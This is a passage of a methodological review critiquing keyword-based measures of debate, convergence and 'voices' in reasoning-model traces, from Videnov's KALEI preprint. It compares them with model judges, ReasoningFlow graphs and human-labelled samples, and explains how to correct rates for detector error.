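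The three-sentence rule penalises models that calculate at length between a question and its answer. Videnov describes the Qwen models as writing thousands of tokens of deliberation, so the rule probably explains some of their low convergence rate, though how much is unknown. False positives like the "therefore" above push the rate up, so the true share of debates that end in a stated decision could be higher or lower than the measured 1 to 21%. Videnov offers the traces on request, and running the detector on them again with windows of 3, 10 and 30 sentences would show whether the models stay in the same order.

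How a program splits text into sentences can affect where an episode ends. One of KALEI's dice games pays 2.31 times the stake on one bet and 5.78 times on another, according to *Cognum* (2026), the platform's technical paper. A program that splits at every full stop would cut a sentence containing both numbers into three pieces and close the episode after that one sentence. The preprint doesn't describe how its splitter handles decimals.

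The same splitting rule can affect models very differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split traces at blank lines into at most eight pieces, which excluded from 0% to 14% of cases depending on the model. Splitting at every new line instead raised the median number of pieces from 2 to 8 for one model and from 7 to 25 for another.

### An unannounced ending is not evidence of a performance

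Boppana and colleagues define "performative" by when the answer settled. Videnov applies the word to debates without a resolution phrase, so that usage depends on whether the text marks an ending. A debate can meet either definition without meeting the other.

The detector marks the betting trace as unresolved whether the objection in sentence (3) changed the bet or the model would have bet 10 from the start. In the second case, adding "So I'll bet 10" after sentence (4) would have made the debate count as converged, and so as genuine rather than a performance in Videnov's terms, even though the debate had no influence on the bet.

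Debate phrases don't show whether a model is still deciding, either. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues defined the commitment point differently from this report so far, as the sentence that most increased a model's confidence in its answer. In mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, hedging language was still frequent after that sentence, when the answer no longer changed. Before it, the model often held a different answer with high confidence and then dropped it. Entry phrases can therefore open episodes whether or not the text affects the answer.

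Videnov may be right that many of these debates are for show, but testing that would require forced answers or probes, and the preprint uses neither. Its strongest claim is that the act of concluding is "structurally absent" from the reasoning, but the detector shows only that a few phrases are missing from a few sentences.

### What speaks for fixed rules

Phrase matching takes almost no compute. A model judge that reads one trace at a time would need about 20,000 calls to cover the rounds from the five models with published counts. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify their traces, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a society of thought*. Videnov presents the fixed rules as an advantage over that approach. Phrase lists remain common as a quick check. For example, *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a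 response as reflective if it contains one expression such as "wait" or "let me check".

Fixed rules also give the same result every time on the same text, which language models may not do even when simply dividing a trace into steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a model's divisions change from one attempt to the next and that the model may alter the wording. It instead uses a fixed pattern that splits at a blank line after the end of a sentence. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a rule-based splitter with GPT-5 Mini on 545 traces, and 91.5% of the splitter's pieces matched. Nearly all the mismatches were places where the splitter had failed to make a cut.

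It is less clear whether one list can serve several models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that "wait", "but", "maybe", "check" and "hmm" were among the most frequent reflection words in all three models it added as a check, and argues that a fixed list generalises. The splitter in *Understanding Failures* needed a separate list of markers for each model. Both can be true, since models may share words of doubt but differ in the words they use to introduce a new step. Resolution phrases matter just as much for convergence rates, and neither project tested those.

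Keyword lists can come close to model judges on a simple task. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) sorted reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else, using keywords and, separately, three model judges. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, particularly if most steps belong in "everything else". Recognising doubt in a single step, as this task required, is also easier than deciding whether an argument several sentences long has ended.

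The strongest advantage of fixed phrases is that anyone can inspect the rules. A reader with the seven printed phrases and the closing rule can find the problems with "therefore" and the three-sentence limit in a few minutes, without access to a model. Inspection has already exposed an error in KALEI. An earlier version of Videnov's platform preprint reported that humans and every AI model had the same weakness in handling dilemmas, with a score of exactly 15.0. Videnov read the scoring code, found a placeholder line that returned 0.15 for everyone, and retracted the claim within three hours.

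KALEI can only partly be checked this way. *Cognum* describes the platform's scoring formulas as trade secrets. Videnov refers readers to the project's documentation for the debate detector's source code and full pattern definitions, so anyone trying to reproduce the 1 to 21% range would have to start there.

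## Counting voices and dissent with keyword lists

After the Deliberation Detector finds the debates in a trace, a second set of phrase lists sorts their content into voices. Videnov calls a model's set of voices its parliament. The preprint reports that a single voice wins more than 90% of debates, and that the larger of two Qwen models has a "richer parliament" than the smaller.

| Voice | Printed keywords |
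|---|---|
| Aggressive | "bold", "double", "high", "maximize" |
| Conservative | "minimize", "protect", "safe", "small" |
| Analytical | "probability", "expected value", "optimal" |
| Intuitive | "gut", "feel", "streak", "sense" |
| Contrarian | "switch", "opposite", "but what if" |
| Neutral | none; it takes whatever the other lists leave unclassified |

Text counts as Neutral only because it lacks the other voices' keywords. The 7 April entry in KALEI's *Scoring Engine Changelog* (2026), which introduced the feature, lists only the other five voices.

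### From keywords to winners and dissent

The preprint defines each summary figure in only a few words, so an invented set of ten debates may help. Six contain no keywords, so Neutral is their only voice. Two contain Neutral and Analytical sentences, one contains Neutral and Conservative sentences, and one contains all three.

The voice distribution is each voice's share of all appearances. If each voice counts once per debate, Neutral appears ten times, Analytical three times and Conservative twice, so their shares are 67%, 20% and 13%. Dissent is the average number of voices per debate. With 15 appearances in ten debates, it is 1.5.

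The preprint does not explain how the software picks a debate's winning voice. The software might pick the voice with the most sentences or the voice of the last sentence, and these can differ. On the project's web page, Videnov equates a consistency of 0.904 with the same voice winning 90% of debates, so if Neutral wins nine of the ten debates, consistency is probably 0.9.

### The winner is the leftover category

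Under the heading "Six Voices. One Dictator", Videnov reports that the Neutral voice wins 90% of debates. This finding may mainly reflect how much text the keyword lists failed to classify. Suppose that each debate has four sentences and that one sentence in 38, at random, contains a keyword. About 90% of debates will then contain no keyword, and Neutral will win all of them, whether or not the models are arguing, because no other voice is present.

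Videnov reports that the pattern holds regardless of model size, but it would also hold for a leftover category, because keywords that miss most of one model's arguments will probably miss most of another's. The preprint has no table of wins by model, so readers can't check how stable the figure is.

The meaning of "winning" is also unclear. No model resolved more than 21% of its debates, so a figure covering all debates must include winners of debates the detector marked as unresolved.

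Publishing the share of debates with no keywords would largely settle this. It would also help to run a placebo test, replacing the five lists with irrelevant words that are just as common in the traces and repeating the count. If Neutral still won about 90% of debates, the original figure would not be evidence of how the models argue.

The abstract also reports that decisions improve dramatically when the Analytical voice overrides the default, but the results section gives no figures for this. Even with figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because a model is more likely to write "expected value" in games where the expected value is easy to calculate, and those may be the games where good decisions are easiest.

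The number of voices per model, which ranges from two for Perplexity's model to six for Qwen 3.5 122B, also depends partly on how often a model debates, because more debates give rare keywords more chances to appear. If a voice occurs in one debate out of 500, a model with 280 debates has a 43% chance of showing it at least once, and a model with 2,120 debates has a 99% chance. Debate rates of 7% and 53% would produce those totals over 4,000 rounds, so the Qwen model could show more voices than Claude Sonnet even if both argued in the same way.

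Videnov reports 20 Neutral and 4 Analytical appearances for Perplexity's model, and describes its parliament as "structurally impoverished". It isn't clear what was counted as an appearance, since the model has 1,275 debate episodes and 24 appearances are far too few for each episode to have a voice.

### Dissent of 0.60 and 0.18

Videnov defines dissent as the average number of voices per episode, but reports 0.60 for Qwen 3.5 122B and 0.18 for Qwen 3.5 27B. If every episode has at least one voice, as the Neutral category should guarantee, the average can't fall below 1, so the software must be calculating something else. The invented debates show how much the choice of calculation matters.

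| Possible meaning of dissent | Ten invented debates | What 0.60 and 0.18 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| All voices per debate | 1.5 | Impossible if every debate has a voice |
| Voices per debate, without Neutral | 0.5 | At least 40% and 82% of debates have no keyword |
| Voices beyond the first | 0.5 | Averages of 1.60 and 1.18 voices |
| Share of debates with more than one voice | 0.4 | 60% and 18% of debates |

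Leaving out Neutral would fit the changelog's list of five voices. It would also fit a 90% win rate for Neutral, at least for the smaller Qwen model, because most of that model's debates would contain only Neutral. But this is a guess.

The preprint refers readers to the main page of KALEI's documentation for the voice rules. That page lists a Deliberation API but does not give the rules. The changelog mentions voices and winners but gives no formula. The sample response in KALEI's *Profiling API* has no field for voices or dissent, and neither *Cognum* nor KALEI's methodology page defines dissent. The most likely remaining places for a definition are the Deliberation API's own reference and the "Parliament & Deliberation" section of KALEI's *FAQ*.

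KALEI also uses "dissent" in a paid service that puts a question to four separately prompted voters. There the word means disagreement among the voters, which anyone can count. This disagreement has no obvious connection to the 0.60 and 0.18 figures.

The figures, whatever they measure, come from one run of each Qwen model. Longer debates also have more chances to contain a keyword. A researcher would need to compare debates of equal length from the two models before concluding that the larger model has a richer debate.

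### Words that create a voice

Several keywords are also ordinary words in the games the models play. KALEI's games include high-low card prediction, where "high" is part of the task. Videnov's platform preprint describes "streak traps", forced sequences of outcomes that a model would find it hard to discuss without using a word from the Intuitive list. *Cognum* describes dilemmas with a "safe option" and a roulette game that tests whether the model will switch to black after six reds.

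The labels below follow from the printed keywords. The sentences are invented.

| Sentence | Keyword | Label | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next card is probably high. | "high" | Aggressive | predicts a card |
| The risk is too high. | "high" | Aggressive | argues for caution |
| I won't switch to black. | "switch" | Contrarian | keeps the current bet |
| Let me double-check the payout. | "double" | Aggressive | checks a number |
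| That makes sense. | "sense" | Intuitive | accepts a calculation |

Even a program that matches only whole words would miscount the sentence about double-checking, because most such programs treat a hyphen as a word boundary. Reasoning models check their work often, so this keyword alone could produce many false counts of aggression. A program that also matches parts of words would find "high" in "highly" and "safe" in "unsafe".

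A researcher can reduce these errors by removing a game's own vocabulary from the lists, or by requiring longer phrases such as "play it safe". Either change moves more text into Neutral, which is already the largest category.

### Arguments without cue words

In the betting trace, the detector's only episode runs from sentence (2) to sentence (5). It includes the objection to betting 20 in sentence (3) and the cautious argument in sentence (4) that betting 10 halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. Neither sentence contains a Conservative keyword, so both count as Neutral. The phrase "expected value" in sentence (1) would count as Analytical, but that sentence comes before the episode. The keyword lists therefore yield only one voice for a debate about whether to take the larger or the smaller risk.

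Some common ways of arguing are particularly hard for keyword lists to classify.

A keyword list can misclassify a sentence that contains a concession. In "Granted, 20 is the optimal stake over many flips, but I have only three left", the keyword "optimal" is part of the point the model concedes. The deciding objection contains no keyword, so the sentence counts as Analytical when a reader would call it cautious.

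The label for a conditional objection depends on its wording. "If the next two flips are tails, I'm out of the game" is Neutral, while "But what if the next two flips are tails?" is Contrarian, even though both express the same worry about losing.

A model may also describe an opposing view only to dismiss it. The sentence "A gambler would feel that black is due after this streak, but each spin is independent" contains two Intuitive keywords but rejects the intuition they describe. KALEI's tests of the gambler's fallacy could easily prompt such sentences, so keyword counts could make a model that reasons well about streaks look like one that relies on intuition.

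Irony is probably rarer in traces, but the lists miscount it too. They would count "Bold plan, staking everything on one coin" as Aggressive, although it mocks the aggressive option.

Translating the keywords would not be enough for other languages. The German word "sicher" means both "safe" and "certain", so a translated Conservative list would match plain statements of confidence. In Polish, the adjective for "safe" changes its ending with gender, number and case, so an exact search for the dictionary form would miss most of its uses. Questions are also an unreliable sign of doubt. *POLAR* (2026), a hand-labelled collection of Polish political radio broadcasts, found that 23% of interrogative sentences did not ask for information and 13% were parts of arguments.

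KALEI's *Ask the Parliament* runs the detector on four models' reasoning about any question a visitor types in, including ethical ones. The keyword lists were written for gambling, so they can't be expected to find the same voices there. Words such as "streak" and "bold" will seldom come up, and "safe" may appear because the question is about safety.

### Positions, reversals and entropy

Dissent could also mean the number of distinct positions in a trace, which for the bet are stakes of 20 and 10, or the number of reversals, where the model moves from one position to another. Videnov's detector records both. Videnov reports no reversals in 1,275 debates for Perplexity's model and concludes that the model's decisions are final once made. The detector may instead have missed positions in that model's prose. Checking a few dozen debates by hand would show which explanation is right.

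Voice counts ignore how evenly the text divides among voices. A trace with 99 Neutral sentences and one Analytical sentence has two voices, as does a trace that splits evenly between them. Entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of categories is, does distinguish them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of voice i, and the result is in bits. It is 0 when there is only one voice and reaches its maximum of about 2.58 when six voices have equal shares. Perplexity's 20 Neutral and 4 Analytical appearances give shares of 0.833 and 0.167:

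H = 0.833 × 0.263 + 0.167 × 2.585 ≈ 0.65 bits

That is equivalent to about 1.6 equally common voices. Without the Neutral appearances, only Analytical remains and the entropy falls to 0. All of the measured variety comes from counting text that matched no keywords alongside four keyword matches.

Entropy also ignores order. If a model's sentences favour 20, 10, 20, 10, 20 and 10, the model switches position five times. If they favour 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10, it switches once, but the entropy over positions is 1 bit in both cases. Research on people has a similar difficulty. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, argues that changes in a group's average opinion and polarisation capture only part of what deliberation does.

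Pooling traces before calculating entropy creates another error. Suppose half of a model's traces are entirely cautious and half are entirely aggressive. The pooled entropy is 1 bit, but no trace contains any disagreement. Calculating entropy for each trace and then averaging the results measures disagreement within traces.

### Mapping which statements conflict

None of these measures records what an objection responds to. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) records this by turning a trace into a graph. It splits the text into nodes, usually one per sentence, and gives each node one of eight labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Each link runs from an earlier node to a later one and has one of 14 labels.

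Six of the link labels matter most for dissent:

- "Support" joins two statements that reach the same claim independently.
- "Attack" joins a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.
- "Positive", "negative" and "uncertain" join a statement to a later comment that approves of it, rejects it or expresses doubt.
- "Backtrack" joins a plan to an alternative that replaces it.

Lee and colleagues split the sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan to verify the result. A phrase search using Videnov's printed lists would instead count "therefore" as a resolution and "double" as an Aggressive voice, even though the model is about to reopen the question.

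Four of the researchers tested the scheme by labelling 31 traces by hand, with two working independently on each. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for links. This is strong evidence that trained people can apply the labels consistently, but these labellers had helped to design the scheme and all worked from the same division into nodes. The score for links also covers all 14 labels together, so agreement on "attack" alone could be lower.

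Lee and colleagues then used Gemini models to label 1,260 traces from five models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debatable statements. Against the hand-made labels, the best models scored 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for links on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score for links rose to 0.869 when the researchers instead compared 30 of the automatic graphs with their own corrected versions. People who start from a machine's answer tend to leave doubtful labels alone, so 0.646 is probably the safer guide for counting attacks.

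The graphs show that disagreement within a trace can be useful. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the corrections. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the model commented on them positively, 66.2% when its comments were uncertain, and 45.6% when they were negative, so nearly half of the steps it rejected were correct.

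Much of a trace also has no bearing on its answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A keyword list gives a voice in an abandoned line the same weight as one in the argument that led to the answer.

Videnov concludes that different laboratories produce fundamentally different parliaments. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models from different developers had very similar patterns of links, and that traces grouped by type of task more than by model. On a scale where 0 means identical, the difference between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 was 0.010, compared with 0.083 between two related models without reasoning training. This makes the shortcomings of the keyword lists a more plausible source of the differences between laboratories, but it doesn't refute Videnov, because the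 two projects tested different models on different tasks.

Counting attack links can also mislead. A proof by contradiction contains an attack on an assumption the model made only to refute it, and Lee and colleagues found 161 such patterns. Correcting an arithmetic slip also counts as an attack. Their rules also link every conclusion to all earlier conclusions about the same question, so a model that states one answer four times and then changes it once produces four attacks.

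Practical objections may not count as attacks under the published definitions. Sentence (3) of the betting trace gives a reason against betting 20, but it doesn't contradict any earlier statement, because sentence (2) is only a question. The trace therefore probably has no attack links.

The links also describe how the text reads, which may differ from how the model produced it. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a method that hides one step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of a later step change. The method's scores predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. An attack link is therefore weak evidence that an objection influenced what came next.

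Another obstacle is the number of language model calls the automatic method needs. It makes a separate call for each node to find its links, and QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics averaged about 456 nodes.

### One trace with high and low dissent

The measures can give opposite results for the same text. Consider this invented trace about the same coin:

Betting 10 is the safe choice. It has positive expected value and a high chance of winning. I feel good about it and see no reason to switch.

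It contains five voices, one per sentence, all favouring the same bet. In a trace that reads "20. No, 10. No, 20. No, 10. No, 20. No, 10.", by contrast, the stake changes with every sentence. The table treats each of those stakes as a stated conclusion and includes the original betting episode.

| Measure | Five voices, one bet | Repeated changes | Original bet, sentences (2) to (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
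| Voices, including Neutral | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy over voices | 2.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct positions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversals | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attack links | 0 | 9 | probably 0 |

Under the definition printed in Videnov's preprint, the trace where every sentence favours betting 10 has five times as much dissent as the trace where the model changes its bet five times.

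## Checking labels against human readers and model judges

Different ways of counting debate and dissent can give opposite results for the same text, so researchers need a standard for deciding which labels to trust, usually careful human reading. If two people following the same written rules agree that a debate ended in a decision, but a detector marks it as unresolved, the detector has probably missed something. Counting these misses in a sample shows how far off the detector's rate is likely to be, and sometimes lets researchers correct that rate.

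### Writing a codebook

For a convergence rate, the written rules, called a codebook, have to define a debate, say where one ends, and say what counts as a resolution. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often models check their own work, and the prompt they gave GPT-5 for sorting the checks would also suit a human reader. The prompt lists conditions that must all hold, gives examples, and ends with questions to answer in a fixed order. It says that what happens in the text takes priority over words such as "verify". To prevent a likely dispute, it also specifies that a check that gives the same result as before never counts as a successful repair.

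A codebook for the betting example might contain these cases, each following the question "Should I bet 20 or 10?"

| Passage | Resolution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| So I'll bet 10. | stated | adopts a stake |
| I'll go with 10. | stated | same decision in other words |
| Betting 10 halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. (Nothing later reopens the question.) | implied | readers can infer the choice |
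| Two losses would therefore cost 40. | none | settles a sum but not the stake |
| So I'll bet 10. But wait, is 20 better? (The trace ends.) | none | reopens the question |

Separate labels for stated and implied resolutions let the researcher calculate a strict rate and a lenient one from the same reading.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose a model produces 2,000 debate episodes, and readers somehow label all of them. Comparing their labels with the detector's gives four counts, invented here:

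| | Readers: resolved | Readers: unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: converged | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Detector: unresolved | 528 | 1,386 | 1,914 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Three measures follow from the table:

precision = correct hits / all hits = 72 / 86 = 84%

recall = correct hits / all true cases = 72 / 600 = 12%

false-positive rate = wrong hits / all cases that are really unresolved = 14 / 1,400 = 1%

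The sample has to include some episodes that the detector marked as unresolved, because all 528 missed resolutions are in that group. A researcher who reads only the 86 hits will find the detector right 84% of the time and may conclude that it works well.

Reading all 2,000 episodes would take too long, so the researcher might read the 86 hits and a random 200 of the other 1,914. About 55 of those 200 will be missed resolutions. Pooling the two groups gives a recall of 72 / (72 + 55), or 57%, which is far too high because the sample contains every hit but only about a tenth of the other episodes. Each of the 55 misses represents 1,914 / 200, or about 9.6, episodes. Weighting the misses by that ratio gives about 526 misses and a recall of 12%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends this kind of weighting for labels on social media posts, and warns that error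 rates from a convenience sample can make a later correction wrong.

The sample should also include passages where the detector found no debate. A debate that starts with "Hmm, 20 seems greedy" contains none of Videnov's printed entry phrases, so it isn't counted. If the debates the detector misses tend to be short and end clearly, the measured convergence rate will be lower than the true rate across all the model's debates, and correcting the labels of detected episodes won't fix that.

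### Labelling blind and measuring agreement

Two people should label the sample separately, without seeing the detector's labels, the model's name, or the answer the model submitted. A reader who knows that the model bet 10 is more likely to interpret "Betting 10 halves both the possible gain and the possible loss" as a decision.

Suppose the two readers label 100 episodes. Both call 20 resolved and 65 unresolved. Reader A alone calls 5 resolved, and Reader B alone calls 10 resolved. They agree on 85%, but they would agree on many episodes even if each labelled at random, because both choose "unresolved" most of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

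κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Reader A calls 25% of episodes resolved and Reader B calls 30% resolved, so:

pₑ = 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is low, the codebook is probably too vague, and the readers should revise it and label a fresh sample. If kappa is reasonably high, they can settle the remaining disagreements by discussion and use the resulting labels as the reference. They should report the kappa from before the discussion, because it shows how much of the detector's disagreement with them could come from the difficulty of the question.

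### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

A detector's observed rate combines the true cases it catches with the false ones it adds:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction requires recall to be higher than the false-positive rate. If the two are equal, the detector marks resolved and unresolved debates equally often, so its output contains no information about the true rate.

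The table applies the first equation to two models that resolve equally many debates. The error rates are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True convergence rate | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 12% | 68% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Resolved debates marked as converged | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Unresolved debates marked as converged | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Observed convergence rate | 4.3% | 21.1% |

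The two models conclude equally often, but their observed rates are about as far apart as the 4% and 21% that Videnov reported for Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap arises only because the phrase list fits one model's wording better than the other's. The correction gives (4.3 − 1) / (12 − 1), or 30%, for Model A, and also 30% for Model B. The example shows only that the detector could produce a gap of this size. Its real error rates on Qwen and Claude could be quite different from those assumed here.

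The correction works here because each model has its own recall figure. If both models shared an average recall of 40%, the correction would give about 8% for Model A and 52% for Model B. Sharing a figure assumes that the labelling method errs in the same way on every model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes. That assumption is hard to defend for a phrase list, so human readers need to label a sample from each model.

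Small samples make the corrected rate very uncertain when recall is low. If readers find 40 resolved debates in a simple random sample and the detector caught 5 of them, the estimated recall is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 26%. With an observed rate of 4.3% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 73%. The corrected rate is also sensitive to the false-positive rate. At a recall of 12%, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 3% lowers the implied true rate from about 30% to about 14%.

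*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty into the final figure. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs, where it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the two error rates within their sampling error, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For convergence rates, the equivalent step is to redraw whole prompts, since debates from the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

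A very low observed rate may be impossible to correct. Videnov's detector marked 1% of Qwen 3.5 27B's debates as converged. If its false-positive rate is also 1%, the formula gives a true rate of zero, but if its false-positive rate is slightly lower, the true rate could be several times the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a similar point about a model judge that screens customer transactions for errors and has a recall of about 0.2. Researchers can learn almost nothing about the true rate from a near-zero rate produced by such a judge.

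*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. It measured recall over types of error but used it to correct a rate calculated as a share of conversational turns, so it treats the corrected figures as rough illustrations. The same problem would arise if a researcher used recall measured on single sentences to correct a rate per debate.

### How well keyword lists find reflection

Several research teams have compared keyword lists with other labels for the related task of finding where a model checks or reconsiders its work. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to save tokens by making models reflect less. They counted a step as reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". To test the list, they split 1,000 traces of a small DeepSeek model solving school-level arithmetic problems into steps at blank lines, and had another model,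 Qwen3-32B, label the steps.

| | Judge: reflection starts here | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword present | 2,899 | 1,577 | 4,476 |
| No keyword | 2,018 | 21,919 | 23,937 |
| Total | 4,917 | 23,496 | 28,413 |

The two methods agreed on 87.3% of steps, but a list that never flagged anything would have agreed on 82.7%. Kappa, calculated from the counts, is about 0.54. Precision was 64.8% and recall 59.0%, with the judge's labels as the reference.

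The keywords matched the judge much better on the total, flagging 15.8% of steps to the judge's 17.3%, because their 1,577 extra hits nearly cancelled their 2,018 misses. A researcher who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the two methods had flagged the same steps. The errors might not cancel for another model, and then the two models' keyword totals would differ even if both reflected equally often.

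Yan and colleagues found two main causes of disagreement. The list missed reflection that was worded differently, such as "Hold on, is that right?", and rechecking that no particular phrase introduced. The false positives came largely from a difference in definition, since the judge marked only the step where a stretch of reflection began, while the list flagged every step that contained a keyword. Some of these errors would disappear if both methods used the same codebook.

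The judge, Qwen3-32B, is also a language model and may be wrong, so the precision and recall figures measure only how closely the keywords match its judgments. And the audited steps may not be typical, since elsewhere in the paper about a third of the same model's steps on the same set of problems count as reflection (16,582 of 50,456), roughly twice the share in the audit.

The keywords were good enough for Yan and colleagues' purpose. They averaged the model's internal activations over reflection steps and over other steps, and used the difference between the averages to make the model reflect more or less. With the judge's labels instead of the keyword labels, the difference pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical) and the results were similar. Averaging over thousands of steps dilutes the effect of wrong labels, but every wrong label changes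 the count used to calculate a convergence rate.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* used longer lists, which include "hold on". It reports agreement of more than 85% between every pair of methods, including 94% between two of the judges, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. But it gives no kappa, precision or recall, and the kappa for a given level of agreement depends on how common each label is. If we treat the labels as a choice between "reflective" and "other", and both methods label 20% of steps as reflection or backtracking, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. If both label only 10% that way, it corresponds to about 0.17. The judges' prompt also included an instruction to choose "others" when unsure, which tends to raise agreement on the largest category.

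Keyword lists and model judges often make different mistakes. A list that includes "check again" will flag "add 1 to k and check again", which is part of an ordinary search. A judge may label a plain search through candidate numbers as self-correction. Counting a step only when both methods flag it removes many false positives, but it also discards real cases that only one method caught. This makes it better for collecting reliable examples than for estimating how often self-correction occurs.

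### How well model judges match a human reader

A model judge can recognise a decision in any wording and use the context. Its labels still need checking against human labels, and some judges have matched them closely. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 sort reflection steps into checks that corrected an error, checks that confirmed an earlier result, and changes of strategy. One human expert then labelled 1,000 of the steps, and the expert's labels matched GPT-5's on 88.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

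Most of the disagreements were the 89 steps that GPT-5 labelled "unable to classify", an option the expert never used. Where both chose a category, they differed on only 24 of 911 steps. GPT-5 found 47 of the 54 checks that the expert considered corrective, and only one of its 48 "corrective" labels was wrong.

However, the sample contained only steps that GPT-5 had identified as reflection. The results show that GPT-5 can sort reflection steps, but not how many it missed. A study of convergence would have the same gap if readers checked only the debates the judge had picked out. Also, only one expert checked the sample, so it is unclear how often a second would have agreed.

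### The society of thought

Kim and colleagues made much heavier use of a model judge. They collected solutions to 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following from two reasoning models and four conventional ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviours in each trace:

- Question and answer: the text asks a question and later answers it.
- Perspective shift: the text moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
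- Conflict of perspectives: the text disagrees with or corrects an earlier view.
- Reconciliation: the text combines or resolves conflicting views, as in "So perhaps both are true if...".

They compared each reasoning model with a related conventional model on the same problems and adjusted for the length of the trace. Longer traces and harder problems both give a model more opportunity to debate, so this removes two explanations that Videnov's comparison leaves open. Reconciliation was 19 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's, and 34 points more common in QwQ-32B's than in its conventional counterpart's.

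These figures don't give a convergence rate, because they measure the share of traces that contain a behaviour, not the share of debates that end in one. A model can also reach a decision without reconciling two views. If it considers bets of 20 and 10, rejects 20 and settles on 10, a strict judge might find no reconciliation.

Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. The average intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between raters on numerical scores, was 0.756, where 1 is perfect. That average covers the four behaviours and four categories for social roles such as asking and disagreeing. It is about 0.72 for the four behaviours alone, and 0.664 for reconciliation, the behaviour closest to convergence. Gemini's counts agreed more closely with those of another model, GPT-5.2, at 0.804 for reconciliation. Two models can misread a trace in the same way, so agreement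 between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

The sample for these checks was apparently small, with 30 traces from the general problems and 50 from a small model during training. Kim and colleagues also used a version of the correlation that normally ignores a constant difference between raters. If Gemini had counted two more reconciliations than the human in every trace, the correlation would have stayed the same. Such a difference does little harm when comparing two models that the judge treats alike, but it matters for anyone who wants to know how often reconciliation occurs.

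### Whether a test on human debates carries over

Kim and colleagues also had Gemini estimate how many distinct perspectives each trace contained, describe the personality and expertise of each, and assign every part of the text to one of them. Videnov attempted something similar with keyword lists for voices. Traces have no speaker labels to check the results against, so Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 public debates among two to eight people, after removing the speakers' names and joining each transcript into one block of text.

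The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The average was 73% when weighted to match the numbers of perspectives the judge found in the models' traces.

Kim and colleagues matched the judge's speakers to the real ones in whichever way gave the highest attribution score. With two speakers, a judge that assigned the whole text to one person would therefore get at least 50%. A score of 82% is well above that baseline, but the judge still attributed nearly a fifth of the text to the wrong person in the easiest case.

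The test is good evidence that the judge can separate voices when different people produced them, but weaker evidence about text from a single model. People in a public debate have different backgrounds and habits of speech, argue for assigned sides, and often address one another directly. A single model writes the whole of a reasoning trace, and there may be no correct number of perspectives for the judge to find. The same passage could come from a model that represents two reasoners internally or from one that has learned that phrases such as "but wait" tend to precede better answers. Kim and colleagues deliberately take no side on a similar question.

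A more practical problem is that every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often the judge finds several voices in a monologue. That error would inflate the measured diversity of a model's trace the most. A high correlation does not rule it out, because a judge that always counted one speaker too many would still have a perfect correlation.

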